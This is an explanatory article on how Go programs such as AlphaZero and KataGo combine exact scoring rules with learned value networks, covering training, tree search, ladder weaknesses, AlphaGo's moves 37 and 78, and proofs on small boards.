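# Exact game rules and learned value networks in superhuman Go programs

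## How is a game of Go scored, and what does a Go program learn?

Go is a two-player board game that arose in China more than 2,500 years ago. The players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chance plays no part, and both players see the whole position. Since about 2017 the best players have been computer programs, which use two sources of information about who is winning. One is an *exact rule*, a scoring procedure that gives every finished game one definite result without any judgement. The other is a *learned evaluation*, a neural network's estimate of who will win from a position. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, which here are finished games. The estimate can be wrong,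 sometimes in positions that an amateur would judge correctly.

### Stones, liberties and life

Once placed, a stone never moves, and it leaves the board only if it is captured. Capture depends on liberties, which are the empty points next to a stone along the lines of the grid. Diagonals do not count, so a lone stone has four liberties in the open, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the group's last liberty, the entire group comes off the board.

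Much of the skill in Go is working out which groups will survive. A group is *alive* if the opponent cannot capture it against correct play, and *dead* if it cannot avoid capture. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. Suppose a black group has no liberties left except its two eyes. White must fill both to capture it. But a white stone in either eye would have no liberties, while the black group would still have one in the other eye, so the white stone would be removed and White could never fill both.

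Calling a group alive or dead is a prediction about moves that nobody has played. A dead group may stay on the board until the end of the game with liberties left, because neither player has a reason to play there. A group's fate is often obvious, but when two groups surround each other and each can survive only by capturing the other, the result depends on a race to fill liberties, and a player who miscounts by one can lose the whole group.

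The rules document of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, defines a stricter notion of a living group that needs no judgement. A group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not remove it even if its owner passed every turn. A short algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 finds these groups. Many groups that players rightly call alive in the middle of a game are not pass-alive, because their owner would have to answer an attack.

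### Repetition, komi and handicap

In a shape called a ko, one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately capture back, which would restore the earlier position and might go on forever. Rule sets differ in how they prevent this. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) condenses the game into ten short rules, now called the Tromp-Taylor rules, which forbid any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the board. Players call this ban *superko*. A variant forbids the repetition only if the same player would be next to move, but this changes the result only in extremely rare cases.

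When the ko rule stops a player from recapturing at once, they will often make a threat elsewhere, wait for the answer, and then recapture, which is legal because the board has changed. A ko in one corner can therefore decide a fight in another. Superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the board, also guarantees that the game ends. Each of the 361 points is black, white or empty, so there are at most 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements, about 10<sup>172</sup>. The players must eventually run out of new ones and pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Japanese rules lack this general ban, so a long cycle can leave a game without a result.

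Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a fixed number of extra points called *komi*. David Wu, who created KataGo, gives 7.5 as the typical figure; the half point prevents ties. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and receives a handicap of several stones, which Tromp and Taylor treat as that many consecutive black moves before White's first. Some rule sets give White a few bonus points to compensate. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a human professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

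### Counting the finished board

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a player's score is the number of the player's stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only the player's colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. White adds komi, and the higher score wins.

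Take a 5x5 board, leave komi aside, and let Black fill the third column and White the fourth:

```
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
```

Black has five stones. Paths from the ten empty points on the left reach only black stones, so those points also count for Black, who scores 15. White has five stones and the five empty points on the right, and scores 10. Black wins by five points.

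The word "only" in the rule can change who wins. Suppose Black had left the bottom point of the third column empty and both players had passed. A path would then lead from the left side through the gap to a white stone. The gap and the ten points behind it would reach both colours, so none of these eleven points would count for either player. White would win by 10 points to 4. Anyone watching would have said the left side was Black's, but such judgments don't affect the score under the exact rule.

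Chinese rules use area scoring, which counts a player's stones and the empty points they surround. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones but not the stones on the board. In the first example, territory scoring gives 10 against 5, the same margin as area scoring, and Tromp and Taylor call the two methods almost equivalent. They differ in how they handle dead stones. Under area scoring, players can capture a dead group by placing stones inside their own area without losing points, because each stone is worth the same one point as the empty point it fills. Under territory scoring, each such move loses a point, so the players need a way to settle which stones are dead without playing it out. To make Japanese-style scoring exact enough for a machine, KataGo's rules document adds two cleanup phases after the main game. In the second, each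 move earns a point of compensation, so players can capture dead stones without losing points.

After two passes, human players normally agree which stones are dead, remove them and count what remains. Wang and colleagues write that players who disagree play on until the matter is clear or a referee decides. In a comment to their rules, Tromp and Taylor let players end the game after two passes by agreeing which points to empty. After four passes, the game ends with the board as it stands. Agreeing on dead stones is usually easy, but it takes judgement. A program that scores the board as it stands doesn't make that judgement, so a single dead stone left inside enemy territory can change its count.

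According to notes on computer Go from the University of Alberta, most Go programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules but ban suicide (a move that takes away the last liberty of one's own group). Wang and colleagues ran all their KataGo matches with a komi of 6.5 under another modified version of these rules, which removes enemy stones from inside pass-alive groups before counting. The rule is still exact because Benson's algorithm, not a player's opinion, determines which stones to remove.

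### Policy, value, search and self-play

All this applies to a finished board. In the middle of a game, the result still depends on future moves, and Go has too many possible positions for any computer to work through every continuation. A program therefore uses its network to estimate the result.

The network takes in a position and has two main outputs, called heads. The *policy head* assigns each possible next move a probability, which is higher for moves that are likely to be good. The *value head* estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time, choosing moves from its policy head with no look-ahead, played at about the level of a top-100 European player.

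*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists the inputs to its network as the stones, the last five moves, the komi and rules in force, and a few facts that ordinary code computes beforehand, such as which stones have one, two or three liberties and which areas are pass-alive. The inputs don't include whether a group is alive in the usual sense, meaning that it can survive against correct play. If the value head correctly evaluates a position that depends on such a group, it learned to do so in training.

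To choose a move in a real game, the program adds *tree search* (in full, Monte Carlo tree search), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On each pass it goes down the tree move by move, favouring moves that have scored well so far, moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position, gets the network's estimate for it, and updates the averages of all the moves that led there. One such pass is a *visit* (or playout), and the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. At the end it generally plays the move with the most visits. If a move looks good at first but leads to trouble a few turns later, its average drops and the search shifts to other moves. However, the same network makes the estimates throughout the tree, so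 the estimates from different visits are not independent.

Visit counts vary widely. Wu's test matches used 1,600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that their KataGo network was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096. They used up to ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The network trains on *self-play*, games that the program plays against itself, without anyone showing it good moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the process for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. The network starts with random numbers, so its first moves are nearly random. The program uses search to choose moves for both sides, then scores the final position by the rules. Training adjusts the value head towards the actual result and the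 policy head towards the moves that the search visited most. The slightly better network then guides the next games, and the cycle continues for millions of games.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from self-play and became stronger. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017 and published in a journal in 2018, applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, though Silver and colleagues used a version that had trained for only three days. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run would have taken a single one of Google's specialised chips about 41 years.

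Outsiders could not run any of these programs, and two projects set out to build public versions. Leela Zero trained for several years on many people's computers. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. When it released the program in May 2018, Facebook (2018) reported 198 wins and 2 losses against Leela Zero, then the strongest public program, and 14 wins without a loss against four of the world's top 30 players. Wang and colleagues later reported 20 wins in 20 games against the four professionals. Leela Zero kept training and eventually overtook ELF OpenGo.

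KataGo began as Wu's attempt to do the same with far less computation. His main run of 2019 lasted 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using roughly a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. The resulting program won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, with both sides at 1,600 playouts per move. Some of the saving came from knowledge of Go that AlphaZero did not use, such as liberty counts, which KataGo's network receives as inputs. A longer run, which ended in June 2020, made KataGo stronger than Leela Zero as well, according to the project's own training history. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020. By autumn 2026 this public run had produced more than 106 million training games and 958 successive networks, according to the project's training site. In August 2026 it switched to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. The newest network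 is also the strongest with a reliable rating.

Researchers who study superhuman play mostly use KataGo, partly because it is strong and partly because they can download everything. Wang and colleagues chose it because it was the strongest program available to the public and because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. The project also publishes its whole training history, so they could train against older, weaker networks first. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared its play with perfect play on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve.

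The name KataGo covers a family of programs, however, so each result about it is for one network at one number of visits under one set of rules. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a network several generations older than the one that leads the ratings in 2026.

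## Where does the exact result enter the program, and where does an estimate replace it?

The exact rule matters most in training, which uses the results of finished games to correct the network. When the program later chooses a move in a real game, it relies almost entirely on the network's estimates.

### The training loop

AlphaZero repeats the following cycle, as Silver and colleagues describe it.

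1. The current network plays both sides of a game. Before each move the program runs a search of 800 visits, then picks a move at random, with probabilities in proportion to the visits that each move received. The randomness gives the program a variety of games to learn from.
2. When the game ends, the program scores the board by the Tromp-Taylor rules and records the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If a game runs past a maximum length, the program stops it and scores the board as it stands.
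3. For each position in the game, the program stores *z* from the point of view of the player to move, together with *π*, the share of the search's visits that each move received there.
4. Training draws batches of 4,096 stored positions and changes the network's internal numbers slightly, so that its outputs move closer to the stored *z* and *π*. The changed network then plays the next games.

The Go run took 34 hours. In that time, 5,000 of Google's chips produced 21 million games, and another 64 made 700,000 updates to the network.

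Some programs also use game results to decide whether a new network is good enough to adopt. AlphaGo Zero accepted one only if it won at least 55% of its test games against the best network so far. KataGo requires 100 wins in 200 games. AlphaZero has no such test and keeps updating a single network.

To save time, a program may resign a self-play game when its estimated chance of winning gets very low. The estimate then determines the label *z* in place of the exact result, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong label. Wu therefore had KataGo play its self-play games to the end. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo searches less and stores fewer of the positions, but the rules still determine the result.

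### The loss function

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the stored data. This number is the loss, and each update changes the network so as to reduce it. For one position, AlphaZero's loss is:

```
l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term is the squared difference between the value head's estimate *v* and the result *z*. The estimate runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so *v* = 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. If the player goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. Averaged over many similar positions, the term is smallest when *v* equals the average result, so if the program wins 70% of its games from such positions, training pushes *v* towards 0.4.

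The second term compares the policy head's probabilities *p* with the search's visit shares *π*. Suppose the search gave three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits, and the policy head gave them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The term multiplies each visit share by the logarithm of the matching probability, adds the products and reverses the sign, which gives 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the policy head's probabilities matched the visit shares.

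The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's internal numbers *θ*, multiplied by a small constant *c*, which is 0.00003 in KataGo. It uses no information about Go. It keeps the numbers small and makes it harder for the network to memorise quirks of individual games.

Only *z* comes from the exact rule. The visit shares come from a search that uses the network's estimates. Because the search looks ahead, the visit shares usually improve on the policy head's initial output, so training the policy head to match them makes the program stronger. But if the search repeatedly misevaluates some kind of position, this training also reproduces the error in the policy head.

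### One visit of the search

At each step down the tree, KataGo follows the move *a* with the highest value of:

```
V(a) + 1.1 × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))
```

*V(a)* is the average of the estimates the search has collected below the move, *P(a)* is the policy head's probability for the move, and *N(a)* is the number of visits to it. The total counts the visits to all the candidate moves. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is proportional to *P(a)* and shrinks as the move collects visits. The constant 1.1 sets how much the search explores.

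Here is an invented position with three candidate moves after 16 visits, so that the square root is 4:

| Move | P | N | V | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The next visit follows B, although the policy head gives A a higher probability. The search then applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, with the signs of the estimates reversed, and continues down the tree until it reaches a new position. Suppose the value head's estimate for that position is −0.30 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The search carries this estimate back up the path, a step called backup. B now has five visits, and its average falls to (4 × 0.20 − 0.30) / 5 = 0.10. With 17 visits in total, B's sum is now 0.33 and A's is 0.35, so the next visit follows A.

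A move with no visits has no average yet, so KataGo starts it from the average of the position it is played from, minus a penalty that approaches 0.2 once the search has tried all the likely moves. If the policy head gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the best alternative is about as good as the position's average, the bonus alone has to make up the 0.2 before the search tries the move. By the formula, that takes about 3.3 million visits, whereas Wu's matches used 1,600 per move.

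### When the search applies the rules

The program has the exact rules and uses them throughout the search for three purposes, which Silver and colleagues list: to work out the position that follows from a move, to recognise the end of a game, and to score a finished position. Only scoring produces a value. The search adds the exact score to its averages when a visit reaches a finished position, and the value head's estimate when it reaches any other position.

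In the opening, the search can't reach the natural end of the game, so almost every value in the tree is an estimate. Near the end of the game, many visits reach finished positions, and the averages include many exact scores. Two consecutive passes can end the game at any time, but the policy head has learned to give passing very little probability while there is still something to play for, and an exact score after two early passes doesn't show what would happen if play continued.

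Older chess programs pass the value of the best line straight up the tree, so one large error in an estimate can decide the move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging is safer because errors in a large tree tend to cancel out, which is true of errors that point in different directions. If 100 independent estimates are each off by about 0.3, their average is off by only about 0.03. But if the network overrates all 100 positions by 0.3, the average is still 0.3 too high. Positions in the same part of the tree share most of their stones, so a network that misjudges a group in one position is likely to misjudge it in the others. Adversaries later exploited shared errors of this kind on groups that form a closed ring.

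### A game's result and a position's true value

With superko and a half-point komi, every game ends and nobody can tie. Every position, together with its history, therefore has a definite *true value*, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. In principle, one could compute it by working backwards from finished positions, where the score decides the winner. An unfinished position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and otherwise it is a loss. On a 19x19 board, this calculation is too large to carry out.

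The stored result *z* is the outcome of one game between two imperfect players, so it can differ from the position's true value. Suppose that Black has a won position but must find the only winning move many times in a row, and that the program finds the whole series in 30% of its games. The rules score each game correctly, but the results average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the value head learns to give Black a 30% chance of winning in a position whose true value is +1. With more games of the same quality, the average would only settle closer to −0.4. The estimate moves towards the true value only if the program gets better at finding the moves, which often happens as training goes on but isn't guaranteed for any particular kind of position.

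The label is also coarse because every position in a game receives the same result. A blunder at move 200 can mark 199 earlier positions as losses for a player who had handled them well. Wu calls the training signal "only one noisy binary result per entire game". His main remedy was to play more games. To do this, KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of its turns, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, and uses 100 and later 200 visits on the others. It stores only the positions with a deep search, because the policy head needs good visit shares. The value head can learn from games of slightly lower quality if there are many of them. The first AlphaGo had already trained a decent value network on games in which the program chose its moves without any search. Even so, KataGo's 2019 run stored 241 million positions from only 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions for each independent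 result.

For small problems, researchers can get the true value from a solver, a program that checks every relevant line of play and returns a proof. Husna and Müller used one for their endgame puzzles. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) extends the idea to problems about whether a group survives, and recommends such solved cases as an exact standard for judging AlphaZero-style programs. It also notes that attempts to settle some notoriously hard classical problems with such programs have not produced definite answers. A long search by an AlphaZero-style program gives a more careful estimate, but it is a proof only if it reaches finished positions in every line that matters.

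### Positions that training does not reach

Game results correct the network only on positions that come up in training, a vanishingly small share of the roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible arrangements. The network has to generalise to the rest, and it mostly does so well, or no program would be superhuman. But the program's own play determines its training examples. If the value head underrates a move, the search gives the move few visits and the program seldom plays it, so few game results correct the estimate. The same can happen with an attack on a group. If the network wrongly rates the group as safe, neither side attacks it, because the same network plays both colours.

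AlphaZero and KataGo counter this with random noise. At the start of each full search in self-play, a quarter of every move's probability comes from a random draw instead of the policy head, so that the search tries some moves it would otherwise ignore. Wu found in informal tests that this was often not enough, because a good move could look bad at first and the search would drop it before reaching the positions that showed its value. KataGo therefore guarantees such a move at least √(2 × P × total visits) visits, where P is the move's probability. With a probability of 1% and 600 total visits, the minimum is between three and four. Afterwards KataGo subtracts the extra visits from the stored shares unless the move turned out well, so that the policy head doesn't learn to play the many bad moves tried because of the noise.

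KataGo also plays some of its games into unusual positions. In 5% of games it plays a few opening moves normally and then chooses the best of three to ten random moves. In 2.5% of positions it branches off to study an alternative move, usually one drawn from the policy head's probabilities. One branch in twenty, or about one position in 800, starts from a completely random move. In most of these branches, KataGo doesn't finish the game and uses the search's estimate as the value label instead of a game result, so the network learns from its own evaluations there.

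Wu used random moves to make KataGo more useful to amateurs analysing their games, since amateurs reach positions that strong programs never would. He expected little effect on the program's strength. The random moves did not target the network's worst errors, and handling an opponent who deliberately seeks strange positions was a separate problem.

### What KataGo learns besides the winner

During training, KataGo's network also predicts the final score difference and the *ownership* of each point, meaning which player holds it at the end of the game. The rules determine both exactly, so one finished game on a 19×19 board provides 361 ownership labels in addition to the winner.

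Wu explains the benefit of ownership labels with a game that a player loses by misjudging one area. The result alone does not identify that area, but the labels show where the network's prediction was wrong. To measure the effect, he trained versions of KataGo for about two days with one component removed at a time. Without the ownership and score targets, the program was 190 Elo points weaker, the largest loss from removing any single component. At that gap, the stronger side wins about three games in four. Wu estimates that the weaker version would have needed 1.65 times as much training to catch up.

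More detailed labels speed up learning, but they still describe the game the program happened to play. If both sides wrongly treat a group as safe and it survives, the ownership labels count its points as its owner's.

Wu's paper explains that KataGo's search uses the network's predicted score, although Wang and colleagues describe the network's additional outputs as training aids with no role in actual play. Their description does fit another of these outputs, a prediction of the opponent's next move. In the search, a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and KataGo adds a smaller amount if the margin is better than it expected at the start of the search, or subtracts one if the margin is worse. This adjustment was at most 0.4 in either direction for most of the 2019 run. The averages in KataGo's tree therefore combine estimates of who will win and by how much.

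The winner can also depend on the rules. A seven-point lead on the board wins for Black with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. KataGo varies the rules between games and gives them to the network as inputs. The 2019 run used two forms of superko, allowed suicide in only some games, and used boards from 9x9 to 19x19. Komi was usually close to 7, but in 5% of games it could be ten or more points away. One network thus learned to estimate the winner under many conditions. But all its training games used the modified form of Tromp-Taylor scoring that doesn't require players to capture dead stones inside pass-alive areas, so it estimates the result under that rule.

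### AlphaGo and move 78

The best-known failure of a learned evaluation before the adversarial work came in the fourth game of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016. Lee had lost the first three games and was in trouble again. According to a 2026 retrospective in the Czech magazine SMARTmania, he thought for half an hour and then, on move 78, pushed a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's reply was a clear mistake.

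WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate "dived" at move 87. So for eight moves, the program chose its moves using an estimate that was far too high. It then played strangely and finally resigned, so nobody scored the board.

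According to SMARTmania, Hassabis said the next morning that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 78 at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for its own move 37 two games earlier. Under the selection formula, moves with such low probabilities get very little of the search, which explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for move 78. It doesn't fully explain the mistake at move 79, because by then the search started from a position that already included Lee's move. Either the value network misjudged the new positions, or the search neglected Lee's strongest follow-up moves because they also had low probabilities. The two published estimates aren't enough to tell which.

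The version of AlphaGo that played Lee evaluated positions in its search by combining the value network's estimate with the results of very fast games played from those positions to the end. The exact scoring rule therefore entered the search even in the middle of the game. But the moves in these fast games were crude, and a correct score for a badly played continuation can mislead as much as a wrong estimate. AlphaGo Zero dropped the fast games and relied on its network.

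### Ladders

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's public version of AlphaZero, had a weakness with ladders that beginners learn to avoid. In a *ladder*, the attacker reduces a stone to one liberty, so its owner has to extend to save it. The extension gains a liberty, the attacker takes it away again, and the sequence repeats diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain. If it runs into a stone of the defender's colour, even a single one on the far side of the board, the defender escapes and the attacker is left with a string of weak stones.

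Facebook AI (2019) reported that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, which human players routinely read 30 or more moves ahead. DeepMind had also found that its program learned them late. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes a test of networks from different stages of training on 100 ladder positions (the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* reproduces the passage). The results improved over time, worsened when the team reduced the size of the training updates, and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally helped but did not eliminate them.

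Ladders are hard to evaluate because one distant stone can change the fate of another, and hard to search because the program has to follow one narrow line to its end. Suppose a ladder fails on its thirtieth move, and the value head wrongly gives the attacker 0.5 at each of the 29 positions before that and −0.9 at the last. The average is still 0.45, which makes the ladder look attractive. If the search stays on this line, it needs about 17 estimates of −0.9 to bring the average below zero. That is easy when the ladder starts in the current position, but a ladder that starts several moves later may get only a few visits.

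Wu avoided most of this difficulty by using ordinary code to work out ladders. The code finds which stones a player could capture in a ladder, both now and one and two turns earlier, and which moves would start a successful one. KataGo's network receives the results as inputs. Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's changes to AlphaZero, taken together, with protecting it from some of the weaknesses already known in other Go programs. But the ladder inputs help only with ladders, and Wu's list of inputs has nothing similar for a group that forms a ring.

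## Why do self-play moves that surprised professionals count as discoveries?

The learned evaluations that are wrong about ladders have also led programs to moves that professionals took for blunders and later copied. Such a move counts as a discovery if it is better than strong players had believed. The exact rule cannot establish that for a single move, because it only scores finished games. The evidence has to come from further games, analysis by stronger programs, professionals' results with the move, or, on very small boards, a proof.

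### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo, playing Black, made a *shoulder hit* on move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. It placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the right side to stop him from building outwards. Players normally use this well-known technique against a stone on the third line, but Lee's stone was on the fourth, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. This was usually considered a bad trade for Black, because White would gain solid territory underneath as Black pushed along the fifth line. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean newspaper, wrote in March 2026 that observers first thought the move was a mistake by AlphaGo, since no human professional would have played it at that point.

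By the time Lee resigned after 211 moves, opinion of the move had changed. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. This estimate came from a policy network that had learned from human games, so it shows how unusual the move was rather than how good. A pointless move on the first line would have received a similarly small number. AlphaGo played the shoulder hit because its search rated the positions that followed it above the alternatives. That rating came from a learned evaluation, with some help from the fast games that this version still played out to the end.

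AlphaGo's win did little to confirm that the shoulder hit was a good move. Had AlphaGo played elsewhere, the remaining 174 moves would have been different, but it would probably still have won, since it won four of the five games in the match. Suppose, with invented figures, that its chance of winning was 85% if the shoulder hit was good and 75% if it was bad. Someone who started at 50% for each and then learned that AlphaGo won should raise the chance that the move was good to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.75), or 53%.

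The same caution applies to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Koreans still call a "divine move", according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Lee won after AlphaGo answered it badly, so the result doesn't show whether the move would have worked against the best reply.

### AlphaGo Zero and the early 3-3 invasion

A long run of wins is stronger evidence than a single win, but mainly about the player rather than any particular move. *Towards a solution of 7x7 Go with Meta-MCTS* reports a program that won all twenty of its games against professionals on a 7x7 board. Its analysis shows that the professional might have won one of those games by playing without error. A perfect record can therefore include games in which the program was in a losing position.

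The longest such run belongs to AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. In 2017 DeepMind reported that the program had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beaten the version that faced Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60 times in a row online. During training AlphaGo Zero found several standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and it later dropped some of them for variations that professionals did not know. Human tradition and AlphaGo Zero had nothing in common except the rules, so a sequence that both reached is unlikely to be an accident of either.

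The programs changed how professionals play the *3-3 invasion*. A player often claims a corner with a single stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. The opponent can invade by playing on the 3-3 point beneath it. The invader normally lives in the corner with a small territory, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to advise against invading early because a wall seemed worth more than a corner while the rest of the board was empty. AlphaGo's later versions invaded early. They also left out a customary exchange on the second line that strengthens the wall, and so could play first elsewhere. Professionals took up the early invasion in 2017, and it has been common since.

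AlphaGo Zero's 100 wins don't show that this opening is good. The program made about a hundred decisions in each game, and the score reflects all of them together. To isolate one move, an experimenter would have to start many games from the same position, half with the move and half with the best alternative, and let equally strong programs finish them. If the move raised the winning chance from 80% to 85%, detecting the difference four times in five would take about 900 games of each kind. Counting wins in professional games wouldn't isolate the move's effect, because the first players to adopt it may be stronger.

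A single win is the weakest evidence for a move. Adoption by professionals is stronger, since they risk tournament games on the move, but they now study with the programs that recommended it, so their choice partly repeats an engine's evaluation. A later, stronger engine's evaluation is better evidence than adoption. A controlled match from the position is better still, because the exact scoring rule decides every game and a wrong value estimate can do harm only by leading a player to a bad move. A proof is the strongest evidence because it covers every possible reply, while a match covers only those its players find.

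### Moves that a search has proved

A proof of a win is a tree with one move at each of the winner's turns and every legal move at each of the opponent's turns. Every branch ends in a finished board that the winner wins under the exact rule, or in a position where a theorem guarantees the winner enough points. Estimates may guide the search for the tree, but they don't decide any branch. A solver usually needs two proofs to find the exact margin. For example, if Black wins with a komi of 3.5 and White wins with a komi of 4.5, perfect play gives Black four points.

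In *Solving Go on small boards* (2003), van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk solved every square board up to 5x5 with the program MIGOS. On 5x5, Black starts in the centre and takes the whole board, 25 points. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), van der Werf and Winands extended the results to most boards of up to 30 points. They call these boards weakly solved, meaning they know a strategy that secures the best result from the empty board, but not the value of every possible position. They also found that human analysts had published wrong answers for several boards. The table gives Black's winning margin, and its last column comes from a later solver that applies superko.

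| Board | Human analysis | MIGOS | With superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4x6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4x7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5x6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |

Some of these errors came from missing a single move. On 4x6, the analysts missed the fifth move, which Black plays on the edge of the board. On 5x6, they considered the right fifth move but rejected it, most likely because they overlooked the seventh move that makes it work. On 3x7, they stopped too early, and a computer could have made the same mistake. MIGOS finds the five-point win when it searches 23 moves ahead, then finds no improvement until it searches 39 moves ahead and finds that Black can capture everything. These moves surprised experts, as move 37 did, and in these cases there is no doubt that the moves are good.

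*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a stranger move on a board with a single row of twelve points, where Black wins by two. The solver normally skips moves that fill the player's own eyes, which look useless, but it could not prove Black's win until Kharma and Schintke let it try them. In one proof, Black fills an eye at move 31, and White captures three stones on the next move. The sacrifice changes which board positions can recur, and so which captures superko forbids.

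Superko also makes boards much harder to solve. A solver that reaches the same position by two routes could normally reuse the first result, but under superko a move may be legal on one route and illegal on the other. Kharma and Schintke prove that reuse is still safe under three conditions that a program can check quickly. The main one is that the new route must not have passed through any arrangement that the winner has to create in the stored proof. An arrangement that only the loser would recreate does no harm, because the ban only takes an option away from the loser. On 3x7, this cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

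The 4x7 board shows how much a proof depends on the rules. MIGOS used a simpler ko rule, under which a pass lifts the ban on recapturing. Kharma and Schintke replayed its published best line under superko and found that White can escape after Black's 25th move. Black attacks and White captures a stone in a ko. Superko bars Black from recapturing, because that would repeat an earlier board position, and any other move would leave Black's group with one liberty. Both players pass, and White's group survives. Black's best result under superko is therefore 12 points, compared with the 28 that MIGOS correctly found under its own rules. Among the larger boards solved under both rule sets, 4x7 is the only one where the answer differs.

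A computer proof also relies on the program being correct. Kharma and Schintke ran about 78,000 checks of their solver, mostly against slower and simpler methods, and found no mismatch. They have published the solver, whereas the earlier solvers of empty boards were never released. But their proofs are not yet in a form that someone else's program could verify.

Van der Werf and Winands thought that programs like theirs should solve 6x6 Go within five years, but seventeen years later it is still unsolved. Kharma and Schintke estimate that their solver would need at least 50 days on one large machine, and the effort grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. When AlphaGo played move 37, about 325 points were still empty, so proving that the move was best is infeasible.

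### Boards with strong evidence and no proof

For boards of 6x6 and larger, the best evidence comes from engines. The KataGo project publishes opening books for small boards, which are large stored trees of analysed positions. The program builds them by searching a position, adding its top-ranked move to the tree, then searching again with that move banned so that it explores moves it would otherwise neglect. The books use a whole-number komi, chosen so that perfect play should end in a tie.

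The KataGo project puts perfect komi for 7x7 at 9 under area scoring and 8 under Japanese rules. As the 7x7 book grew to fifty times its early size, KataGo hardly ever changed its evaluation of the main lines in the first five to seven moves. The project suspects that most of its preferred lines are optimal but has no proof. The Japanese value was a small discovery. In *Perfect komi on 7x7 Go, Japanese rules*, Wu, posting as lightvector, reports never having heard anyone seriously claim a value other than 9 for either rule set.

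Evaluations on larger boards are less settled. On 8x8, some lines that looked tied after millions of visits turned out to be losses when the book went deeper. The 9x9 books, which use a network trained specially for that size, grew by about 70% in February 2026, and the new analysis changed several lines from tied to won or lost, or the reverse. An evaluation that survives a fifty-fold increase in search is more trustworthy than one that keeps changing. By that standard, a verdict on a 19x19 opening move deserves less trust than the 9x9 verdicts that were overturned, because a search on the full board covers a far smaller part of what could follow.

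### Checking KataGo against solved positions

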